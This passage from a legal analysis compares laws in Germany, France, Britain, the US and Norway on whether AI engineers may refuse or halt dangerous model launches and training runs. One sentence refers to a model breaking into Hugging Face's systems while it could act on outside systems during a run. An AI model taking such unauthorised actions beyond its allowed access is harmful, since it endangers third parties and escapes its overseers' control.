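It is also unclear whether "other persons" includes the public. The directive's stated aim is worker safety, so an employer could argue that the phrase means colleagues and perhaps visitors. But the drafters wrote "other persons present" in the provisions on first aid and evacuation, and left out "present" in Article 8(5). Article 13 also requires workers to take care of anyone affected by their actions at work. The phrase therefore seems to include the public, though the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on it.

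As with the Whistleblower Directive, an employee has to rely on national law. Germany's workplace-safety statute follows Article 8 closely, including the condition that the superior cannot be reached. A Berlin engineer in Case B therefore gets little protection from it and has to find it elsewhere.

### Germany: the doctors and the anti-nausea drug

In the 1980s the German arm of the British drug company Beecham was developing a drug to suppress nausea and vomiting in cancer patients. According to an internal document, the market would be much larger if the drug could also treat radiation sickness, including after a nuclear war. Doctors in the research department feared that armies would use it to keep irradiated soldiers fighting, and that this would make nuclear war easier to contemplate. They refused to work on it on grounds of conscience, and the company dismissed them.

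Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, ruled on the dispute on 24 May 1989, in case 2 AZR 285/88. An employer must be reasonable in exercising its right to give orders, and the court held that it may not assign work that puts an employee in an avoidable conflict of conscience. The court did not ask whether the doctors were right about nuclear war, or whether most doctors would have agreed with them. It set aside the lower court's judgment for the company and sent the case back.

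The decision was much more generous to conscience than *Pierce v. Ortho*, the New Jersey case about the saccharin formula.

Protection for conscience is still limited, because the court weighs it against the employer's constitutional freedom to run a business. A Munich judgment, ArbG München's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), takes three factors from the 1989 decision: how severely the order affects the employee's conscience, how likely the conflict is to recur, and how far the employee accepted such limits by signing the contract.

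The Bundesarbeitsgericht explained in more detail how this works in a later case, *Kündigung wegen Glaubenskonflikts* (2011), about a Muslim shop worker who refused to stack shelves with alcohol. The judges doubted that mainstream Islamic teaching forbade him to stack bottles, but held that this did not matter. He had to show a concrete and serious conflict with his faith and make clear exactly which tasks it ruled out. Because he had done so, the order was not binding and his refusal was not a breach of contract.

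He could still lose his job, because an employee who cannot do part of the agreed work for reasons of conscience may give the employer a personal ground for dismissal, much as a long illness can. That ground fails if the employer could reasonably give the employee other useful work, even on changed terms. The employee has to outline what that work might be, and the employer has to prove that none was available. The court sent the case back because nobody had established whether the man could have worked with bread or vegetables instead.

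Under the 2011 decision, an employee loses the right to object only if they knew when they signed that they could not do any of the promised work. If the conflict was merely predictable, the employee can still object, but the employer need only consider transfers that are obvious and easy to arrange. A frontier developer therefore could not defeat an objection just by arguing that anyone who joins knows it will launch powerful models.

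### Case B in Berlin

An engineer in Berlin who refuses Friday's launch would have a good case under these rules if the objection is one of conscience. The Bundesarbeitsgericht defines a decision of conscience as a serious moral decision, about good and evil, that a person feels unconditionally bound to follow. An engineer who says they cannot help release something likely to be used for mass killing is describing a conflict of conscience, but an objection that the tests were badly designed is a professional opinion.

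Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) set a similar limit in *9 ObA 31/91* (1991). It held that if employees can refuse work on grounds of conscience at all, they must be following a command of conscience that grips the whole personality, and that views about politics and social justice are not enough. The ruling does not bind German courts, but a German employer could make the same argument against an engineer whose real complaint is that AI companies are moving too fast.

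The Munich judgment shows that an employee can prove a sincere conflict of conscience and still lose. A tram driver and recognised conscientious objector refused to drive a tram painted in camouflage to advertise the German army. The court believed him, but it thought that driving a tram with an advertisement on it affected his pacifism only marginally, and he had been assigned that tram once in about 21 months. The operator would have had to plan around him and at least two colleagues every day, and perhaps around many more of its 5,000 staff if they objected to other advertisements. The court declared that he had to drive the tram. His appeal was pending when the judgment was published.

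An engineer's objection to launching a model that might help someone kill thousands of people is much more central to their conscience than the driver's objection to an advertisement was. A single launch is also easier to reassign than a daily rota. The employer has a stronger case if its staff release new models every few weeks and the engineer would object to most of them, or if nobody else can do the task in time. Under the 2011 decision, a business interest may sometimes justify asking an employee to put their beliefs aside for a short while, and an employer may expect some notice.

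Germany's Federal Administrative Court relied on freedom of conscience in 2005 when it cleared an army major who had refused to work on a military software project. He refused because his superiors could not rule out that the project would support the war in Iraq. According to Hebeler's *Der Widerstreit von Gehorsamspflicht und Gewissensfreiheit des Soldaten*, this was the first decision to accept that an order may not bind a soldier whose conscience forbids it. Soldiers come under different rules from employees, but it would be odd if a civilian engineer, who has no military duty of obedience, had less freedom to refuse.

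An engineer who refuses before a court has ruled risks dismissal without notice. In *2 AZR 569/14* (2015), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that persistently refusing work while wrongly claiming a right to do so can be misconduct serious enough to justify it. Under German law, the engineer must therefore be right that their conscience outweighs the employer's interests, even though they need not be right about the danger. They can reduce the risk by explaining the conflict as early as possible, saying exactly which tasks it covers, and offering to do others. Anyone dismissed has only three weeks to go to court.

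New staff and staff in small offices have much less protection. A US developer with eight employees in Berlin would probably fall outside the dismissal statute, because German courts generally count only staff in Germany. Even outside the statute, an employer must act in good faith. The Bundesarbeitsgericht ruled on that ground for a salesman who said his employer had dismissed him during probation for being gay (*2 AZR 617/93*, 1994). An employer also may not punish someone for properly using a legal right, but the employee has to show that this was the employer's essential motive. A medical assistant without a Covid vaccination lost on that rule in *2 AZR 309/22* (2023), where the court held that dismissing the assistant to protect patients and colleagues from infection was not a punishment.

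### France: withdrawal for oneself, alerts for the public

France gives employees a right to withdraw from danger and a separate right to warn about danger to the public. An engineer in Case B would need a right to withdraw from work because it endangers the public, which the Labour Code does not provide.

Article L4131-1 lets an employee withdraw from a work situation if they have reasonable grounds to think it presents a grave and imminent danger to their own life or health. They must alert the employer immediately but do not need permission. Under Article L4131-3, the employer may not punish them or deduct pay if they had reasonable grounds, even if there was no danger. A dismissal for legitimately using the right is void, so the employee can ask for the job back.

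This right strongly protects a technician told to enter a laboratory with faulty ventilation, but not an engineer who is safe in a Paris office and worried about harm to strangers. The engineer could argue that they would be among the victims of a pandemic, but a court would be unlikely to accept this because the danger would not come from their own work situation.

Article L4133-1 requires employees to alert their employer immediately if they believe in good faith that products or manufacturing processes the business uses pose a serious risk to public health or the environment. The risk does not have to be imminent or unlawful. France's general whistleblower law, which covers threats to the public interest, should protect the employee from retaliation for the alert.

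The provision was written in 2013 with chemicals and medicines in mind. A model that gives practical help with a pathogen plausibly creates a serious risk to public health, but a company could dispute that software is a "product" in this sense. The engineer can avoid much of that argument by relying on the general whistleblower law, which has no such wording. Either way, the law protects the warning but contains nothing about refusing to make or release the product afterwards.

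French courts also do not recognise a general objection of conscience like the German one. In 1998 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, ruled against a Muslim butcher in Mayotte who had asked to stop handling pork. It held that an employer does nothing wrong by asking an employee to do the work they were hired for, unless the order offends public policy. Some professions, such as journalism and medicine, have conscience clauses, but software engineering does not.

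An engineer might have a stronger claim under freedom of expression, which French courts protect strongly at work. In 2022 the same court ruled for a consultant who had lost his job partly because he refused to join in his firm's "fun" culture, which included drinking sessions. The court treated his refusal as part of his freedom of expression. The ruling would help an engineer who objects loudly to a launch. It is much harder to apply to someone who declines a core task, because almost any refusal to work could then count as an opinion.

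The Paris engineer is therefore left with the general rule on dismissal. The employer must show a real and serious cause, and any remaining doubt benefits the employee. A judge might find dismissal excessive for one refusal by an engineer with a good record, especially if a colleague could do the work. But refusing a lawful order is an ordinary ground for discipline. An employee who wins only under the general rule usually receives compensation within a statutory scale rather than getting the job back.

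### Great Britain: the chef who refused to cook

British law comes closest to a right to refuse work that endangers the public. Section 100(1) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes certain dismissals automatically unfair, so the employer cannot defend them as reasonable. Paragraphs (d) and (e) put Article 8 of the 1989 directive into British law, and they remain in force even though the United Kingdom has left the EU. The Employment Rights Act 2025 does not appear to have changed either paragraph.

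Paragraph (d) protects employees who leave their workplace, or refuse to return to it, because of a danger that they reasonably believe is serious and imminent and that they could not be expected to avert. Like Article 8(4), it does not protect an engineer who is safe at their desk.

Paragraph (e) protects an employee who, in circumstances of danger that they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent, takes or proposes "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons from the danger". Parliament left out the directive's condition that the employee's superior cannot be reached, so the British version can apply even when a manager is present and giving the order.

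In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef lost his job after refusing to cook food he thought unfit to eat. An employment tribunal rejected his claim because it took "other persons" to mean fellow workers, and only customers were at risk. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the words include members of the public and sent the claim back.

*Masiak* matters for AI work in two ways. First, the people in danger were the company's customers, as they would be in many model launches. Second, the danger depended on the chef doing his task. Nobody would have become ill if the food had stayed in the kitchen, so refusing was enough to protect the public. But the appeal was about the meaning of two words, and it did not establish that the danger was serious and imminent, or that refusing was an appropriate response.

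Later decisions have mostly strengthened the protection. In *Oudahar v Esporta* (2011), another chef refused to mop behind kitchen equipment because he had seen exposed wires. His manager thought the area was safe and dismissed him. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the employer's disagreement was irrelevant. A tribunal should ask whether the employee's belief was reasonable and the step they took was appropriate, and then whether that step was the main reason for the dismissal. No later appeal decision appears to have rejected the reading of "other persons" in *Masiak*.

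Paragraph (e) protects engineers from their first day of employment, and compensation for those who win has no statutory cap. They cannot, however, ask for the temporary order that keeps some other whistleblowers in their jobs until the hearing. Since 2021, a parallel rule on treatment short of dismissal has covered many people who are not employees, after the High Court held that the government had implemented Article 8 too narrowly. A freelance tester whom a company drops for refusing to certify a model might be able to use this rule.

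### Case B in London

The engineer in London would rely on paragraph (e) and would have to persuade a tribunal that refusing was an appropriate step. Under the Act, the tribunal considers all the circumstances, particularly what the employee knew and the advice and facilities available. The company could argue that a refusal protects nobody if a colleague launches the model an hour later, and that the appropriate step was to warn a more senior manager. The engineer could reply that another cook could have prepared the food in *Masiak* too. The engineer's position is better if they warned the company first and offered to help fix the problem, because the refusal then looks like part of an attempt to protect people.

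British whistleblower law protects employees who warn of what they reasonably believe is a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the conduct causing it is lawful. But courts can separate the warning from what the employee does alongside it, as in *Bolton School v Evans*.

Conscience is a weaker legal ground for refusing work in Britain than in Germany. The Equality Act 2010 protects philosophical beliefs, and in *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009) the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a belief in a moral duty to act on climate change could qualify. But the tribunal excluded opinions based on the information currently available. A belief that humanity must not build uncontrollable machines might therefore qualify. But an engineer usually refuses a particular launch because of a judgment about that model, such as that it failed its biological tests, and this would not qualify.

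If the claim under paragraph (e) fails, an engineer with enough service can still claim ordinary unfair dismissal. The tribunal would ask whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed someone for this refusal. A company that dismissed a long-serving engineer without a warning or a proper hearing might lose, but one that followed a fair procedure would have a good defence.

### Can a delayed AI risk be imminent?

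The London claim is likely to depend on whether the danger counts as "imminent". The chef's customers might have eaten the food within minutes, but a model that helps with biological weapons could be public for months before anyone tries to use it for that purpose, and perhaps nobody ever will.

The engineer's best answer is that only the danger has to be imminent, not the injury. The French labour ministry's guidance on the right to withdraw makes this distinction for radiation, where the danger is immediate even though a cancer may take years to appear. On this view, a launch exposes the public to danger on the day it happens, however long the harm takes.

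The comparison with radiation is helpful but imperfect. Radiation damages the body at the moment of exposure, whereas a released model harms no one until someone chooses to misuse it, gets past any other safeguards, and succeeds. A tribunal could reasonably conclude that such a danger is serious but not imminent.

Whether the danger counts as imminent may depend on how the company releases the model. If customers use it through the company's own servers, the company can add a filter or withdraw the model after release, so the engineer has time to persuade someone. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them within hours and nobody can recall the copies. Refusing before publication is then the last chance to prevent the danger, which is a good reason to call the danger imminent even if an attack is months away. No British appeal court appears to have considered this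 argument.

In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting* (2022), the Court of Appeal accepted that a danger at work can count under paragraph (d) even if people face the same danger elsewhere. A man had stayed away from his factory early in the Covid pandemic because he feared infecting his vulnerable children. He lost because the tribunal did not think he reasonably believed that the workplace was seriously and imminently dangerous, given that the factory was large, few people worked there and the company had taken precautions.

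An AI company would use its safety tests in the same way, arguing that no reasonable engineer could still have expected disaster. As under New York's section 740, the engineer would need to point to a specific danger that the tests missed.

Refusing to start a training run is harder still to justify under paragraph (e), since the finished model may be months away and the company can test it before release. The exception is when the model can act on outside systems straight away during a run or test. An engineer who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in, for example, could have called the danger imminent. But paragraph (e) concerns danger to people, so an attack on a website's servers would count only if someone's safety depended on them.

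## Is anyone protected for stopping work that others would continue?

Very few laws protect an employee who stops work that colleagues want to continue, and none appears to cover AI development in general. The closest American parallels are the rules for railways and Department of Energy sites. Norway has a broader rule that lets workers' elected safety representatives halt other people's work.

### Three ways to halt work

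An engineer can halt AI work by:

- withholding an approval that the job requires, such as a safety lead's signature on a release form
- using a stop power that the employer has granted, such as a procedure that lets an on-call engineer pause a training run when a monitor raises an alarm
- stopping the work without authority, for example by ending a run that belongs to another team.

Statutes on refusal usually protect someone who "refuses to participate" in an activity. Withholding approval fits those words fairly well, because the company has asked the safety lead to take part in the launch by signing. If the launch is lawful, the safety lead still needs a statute that covers dangerous activity, as New York's does.

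Protection for refusing to participate fits less well when an engineer uses a granted power to stop a run. Stopping a run is an action rather than a refusal to act, and the engineer may have had no part in the run. The engineer could answer that the procedure made them responsible for the run, so letting it continue would have been participating. New York and New Jersey also protect an employee who "objects to" an activity, and pausing a run under the company's own rules is arguably a strong form of objection. No court appears to have decided the point.

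Without such a statute, the company's permission to pause work may not protect the engineer from dismissal. The company would find it hard to call the pause misconduct, but an at-will employer can dismiss someone without misconduct. A written promise might help. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's highest court held that promises of job security in a staff manual can bind the employer unless the manual clearly says otherwise. Many manuals include such a disclaimer.

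A large frontier developer takes on a firmer obligation if it describes the stop power in its published safety framework, because SB 53 requires it to comply with the framework. Suppose the framework requires a review before anyone restarts a paused run, and managers order a restart without one. Section 1102.5(c) could then protect engineers in California who refuse to help, because the restart would break the law. It would not necessarily protect the engineer who paused the run.

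Stopping work without authority is the hardest case to defend. The run was someone else's work, so the engineer who stopped it was not refusing to do their own. The refusal amendment that AIWI and CARMA proposed for S. 1792 would probably not help the engineer either.

### The railway inspector's right to withhold approval

Congress has expressly protected some railway workers who withhold an approval. Under 49 U.S.C. 20109(b), which appears in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, a railroad may not punish an employee for "refusing to authorize the use of any safety-related equipment, track, or structures". The protection has five conditions:

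1. The employee is responsible for inspecting or repairing the equipment, track or structure.
2. The employee believes that it is in a hazardous condition.
3. The employee refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative.
4. A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that the hazard presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and that there is too little time to remove the danger without refusing.
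5. Where possible, the employee has told the railroad about the hazard and said that they will not authorise the equipment unless someone repairs or replaces it.

None of these conditions requires a breach of the law, so the statute protects the railway equivalent of Case B.

Suppose Congress wrote the same clause for AI, and a safety lead refused to approve Friday's launch after finding that the model gives working instructions for making a pathogen. The safety lead would meet the first condition if the company had made them responsible for evaluating the model, and the second if they sincerely thought it dangerous. The third would be harder to meet, because the company could say there was a reasonable alternative, such as approving the launch with an extra filter or referring the decision to a senior committee. A careful safety lead would propose those alternatives first and record the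 answer.

The fourth condition would probably decide the case. A locomotive with failed brakes can kill someone on its next trip, but the danger from a model is often delayed. As in London, the safety lead would have the best argument if the company was about to publish the model's weights. The safety lead could easily meet the fifth condition with an email describing the danger and what the company would have to fix.

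The clause protects the inspector's job, but it does not stop the railroad from asking another qualified inspector to approve the locomotive. An AI company could similarly ask someone else to sign off.

A matching statute for public transport, reproduced in OSHA's *National Transit Systems Security Act (NTSSA)*, also binds an agency's contractors and subcontractors, whom the railway clause does not mention. An AI version would need to include contractors too, because developers hire outside firms to test their models, and a testing firm might otherwise dismiss a cautious employee to keep a client.

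### Safety staff whose job is to object

Employers sometimes argue that whistleblower law protects only people who go beyond their job duties, and that safety staff who object to a product are just doing their jobs. If courts accepted this argument, the people whose approval is most likely to be required would have the least protection for withholding it.

Joel Lippman was the chief medical officer of Ethicon, Johnson & Johnson's surgical device subsidiary. He sat on a quality board that had "the final say" on whether to recall a product or correct it in the field, alongside the heads of research and operations and the chief financial officer. Lippman objected to several products he considered medically unsafe, saying they should be kept off the market, withdrawn or studied further. In April 2006 he was pressing for the recall of one of them, DFK-24. Other executives resisted, but Ethicon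 recalled it by early May and dismissed him on 15 May.

The company said it had dismissed him for an inappropriate relationship with someone who worked for him. The executive who gave that reason admitted that the person had never reported to him directly. She also knew of no one the company had previously disciplined for such a relationship.

In *Lippman v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2015), Justice LaVecchia of the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that CEPA, the state's whistleblower statute, protects employees even when they are doing their ordinary duties. The trial judge had rejected Lippman's claim because raising safety issues was his job. Ethicon argued that an employee cannot logically object to a policy he is helping to write. LaVecchia replied that to "object" means to express disapproval or an opposing view. She also read the words "refuses to participate" as a sign that the statute covers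 ordinary duties, since employers usually ask people to participate in things that are part of their job.

An intermediate court had also ruled for Lippman, but it would have required safety staff either to refuse to take part or to try every internal means of securing compliance. The Supreme Court of New Jersey removed this condition because the statute does not contain it. A safety lead in New Jersey who votes against a launch therefore doesn't have to appeal to the chief executive and then the board before CEPA applies.

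*Lippman* helps an AI safety lead, but it concerned objections rather than a veto, since Lippman was one member of a board that had the final say. He still had to meet CEPA's usual standard of belief. The ruling only allowed his claim to continue and did not settle why Ethicon dismissed him.

Ethicon warned that protecting such staff would make it risky to remove anyone whose judgement was mistaken or too conservative, and that companies would stop trusting employees with safety decisions. In the New Jersey Civil Justice Institute's *Lippman v Ethicon Brief* (2014), two business groups similarly argued that the protection would create bad incentives. The worry is reasonable because a company may be unable to dismiss a safety lead whose beliefs are reasonable but much more cautious than everyone else's, though it can still dismiss one whose beliefs are unreasonable. An AI company could avoid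 the problem by never requiring any individual's approval. A law that protects people who withhold approval may therefore do little unless another law, or the company's safety framework, requires an individual's approval.

### The teacher who broke into the school's network

Michael Evans taught technology at Bolton School in England and thought its computer network was insecure. To prove it, he used a pupil's computer to disable some of the network's service accounts. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Unfair dismissal and protected disclosure* reports that he told the head of his department beforehand and the headmaster afterwards. After the school gave him a formal warning, he resigned and claimed that it had in effect dismissed him for whistleblowing.

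In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), the Court of Appeal ruled against Evans, who had broken into the school's network to show that it was insecure. Lord Justice Buxton gave "disclosure" its ordinary meaning, which did not cover the break-in. The school had warned Evans for "irresponsible conduct", not for telling it about the security problem. The statute would have protected a memo saying that the network was insecure.

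It is unclear how much authority Evans had. According to *When is disclosure not disclosure* (Barnett, 2006), Evans had obtained permission in advance, which is more than telling a colleague his plan. If so, the ruling is a warning even to engineers who think they have authority, because informal permission from one manager may not persuade a court that they acted responsibly.

British courts still distinguish between a whistleblower's disclosure and related conduct. In the Court of Appeal case *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the bank's head of financial audit, Ling Kong, had warned that a standard contract was unsuitable for how the bank was using it. She also questioned the head of legal's awareness of the problem. The bank dismissed her, and the tribunal found that it did so mainly because of her personal criticism of a colleague, not the warning. Lady Justice Simler upheld that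 finding and gave hacking into an employer's computer system as an example of conduct that a tribunal may separate from a disclosure.

Simler declined to limit this principle to serious misconduct. A tribunal has to find the decision-maker's real reason for the dismissal and decide whether it is "genuinely separate" from the disclosure. If the whistleblower behaved reasonably, the tribunal should examine the employer's explanation with particular care. Protect's *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022), a statement by a whistleblowing charity that intervened in the case, calls the decision worrying because an employer can dismiss someone for how they raised a concern, even if they did so reasonably. Kong lost the special protection for whistleblowers but still won an ordinary unfair-dismissal claim.

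The same reasoning is much more damaging to an engineer who ends a training run. Simler pointed out that Kong could have raised her concern without criticising her colleague. An engineer can likewise warn a manager that a run is dangerous without ending it, so the company can quite easily treat the halt as conduct separate from the warning.

American courts have made similar distinctions. A New Jersey blood-bank supervisor who destroyed samples, apparently in protest, lost the case. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996), an employee who suspected age discrimination had searched his supervisor's office and copied confidential papers. A federal appeals court held that the law protected him for opposing discrimination, but not for the search.

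*NLRB v. Fansteel* (1939) is closer to a case of halting work that others would continue. Workers at a metal plant near Chicago occupied two key buildings and stopped production. The company had broken labour law by refusing to bargain with their union, but the Supreme Court held that it could still dismiss them because, although they were free to stop working, they had no right to seize the plant. An engineer who locks colleagues out of a computing cluster is in a similar position, even if the company is also in the wrong.

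The engineer may risk prosecution as well as dismissal. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), an appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had deleted his employer's backups and disabled its alerts. His job gave him access to the systems but not permission to damage them. Pausing a run to prevent a disaster is less destructive than deleting files, and the motive is far better. But under the federal computer-crime statute, damage includes making a system or program unavailable, so a prosecutor could at least consider a charge.

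British law on danger at work may be more helpful to someone who stops work. Under the rule at issue in *Masiak*, ending a run that put the public in immediate danger could count as an "appropriate step". *Bolton* would not defeat the claim, because it concerned the meaning of "disclosure".

### What a right to halt would have to define

A statute protecting people who halt work would have to specify who may do so, what danger justifies it, what they must believe, whom they must tell, how long the halt lasts and who can lift it. The railway statute covers only some of these points, because it protects the inspector but lets the railroad decide what to do next. Section 6-3 of Norway's Working Environment Act covers all of them.

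| Question | US railway statute | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Who may halt the work? | Staff responsible for inspecting or repairing the equipment | Elected safety representatives |
| What danger justifies it? | Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Immediate danger to employees' life or health that nobody can avert in another way |
| What must they believe? | Good faith, and a reasonable person would agree | The representative's own assessment |
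| Whom must they tell? | The railroad, where possible | The employer, without delay |
| How long does the halt last? | Not stated | Until the labour inspectorate decides |
| Who can lift it? | Not stated | The labour inspectorate |

The Norwegian representative may stop only as much work as the danger requires, and is not liable for the company's losses. A US Department of Energy rule, 10 CFR 851.20, gives workers at many of the department's contractors' sites a weaker right to stop work. They may halt tasks that expose employees to serious hazards, but they must act responsibly and follow the site's approved procedures. The rule lists declining a task as a separate right, which suggests its drafters did not think a right to refuse was enough.

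Neither rule would protect an engineer who halts a launch to protect the public, because both concern danger to employees. An AI statute would have to cover danger to the public as well. It could borrow the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from existing whistleblower law and add a minimum level of harm, such as death or serious injury. It would also have to address how imminent the danger must be, perhaps by letting someone halt work at the last point when the company can still prevent it. That point might be just before the company publishes a model's weights, or before it starts a test in which the model can act on outside systems.

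The power to stop work should probably belong to a few named people, such as the safety lead for a launch and the engineer on duty during a training run. Norway trusts its representatives' own assessment, but an inspectorate can review a factory hazard fairly quickly. A standard of reasonable belief would suit AI better, since experts disagree more about models than about factory hazards and a wrong decision could have worse consequences. California's rule for refusals, which requires the employee to be right about the law, would make the power almost useless because nobody can settle a legal dispute while a run is in progress.

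The holder should have to notify a senior manager at once and describe the danger in writing, so that the company can respond and a court can later judge the belief on the evidence available at the time.

Deciding who can lift the halt is the hardest part. If the manager who ordered the launch can lift it, the power to halt work is little more than a right to object. Norway can leave this decision to its inspectorate, but the United States has no agency that decides whether a model is safe enough to launch. A committee of the company's board is the most practical substitute. No member's pay should depend on the launch date, and the committee should have to give written reasons. The statute could also end the halt automatically after a few days unless the committee extended it.

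### False alarms and late reports

The strongest objection to a right to halt is that it gives power to whoever is most worried. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several people can act alone, the person with the most extreme judgement often decides for everyone. Suppose 20 engineers judge independently, and each has a 2 percent chance of wrongly halting a safe launch. The chance that at least one halts it is about 33 percent, compared with about 4 percent for two engineers. Requiring both engineers to agree to halt would make false alarms rarer still, but either could then block a justified halt.

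Protection for halting work could be abused, as protection for refusals could. A team might halt a rival team's project to delay it. Requiring a written explanation and a reasonable belief in the danger would discourage some of this. The statute could also forbid a second halt over the same danger without new evidence.

A short halt may cost less than it first seems. Suppose a training run uses 100,000 chips that each cost $2 an hour. Leaving them idle for three days would waste $14.4 million. That expense is worthwhile if the halt has more than about a 1.4 percent chance of preventing a $1 billion accident, which is roughly SB 53's threshold for property damage. This estimate leaves out customers lost to a competitor, which could be the larger cost when a company delays a launch. It also assumes that someone uses the three days to fix the problem, since only postponing the accident would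 gain very little.

Reporting avoids most of these drawbacks, but it is often too slow. SB 53's internal channel and the EU's AI Office may take weeks or months to respond. That delay is tolerable if the breach is continuing or the company can withdraw the model. It is far too long if the company plans to publish a model's weights within days, so this situation is the strongest case for giving someone a legal right to halt work.

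Even then, the right need not be a permanent veto. Once an independent committee had examined the evidence and lifted the halt, the safety lead would have to let the launch go ahead. The statute could still protect the lead for declining to sign the approval personally, as long as someone else could sign it.
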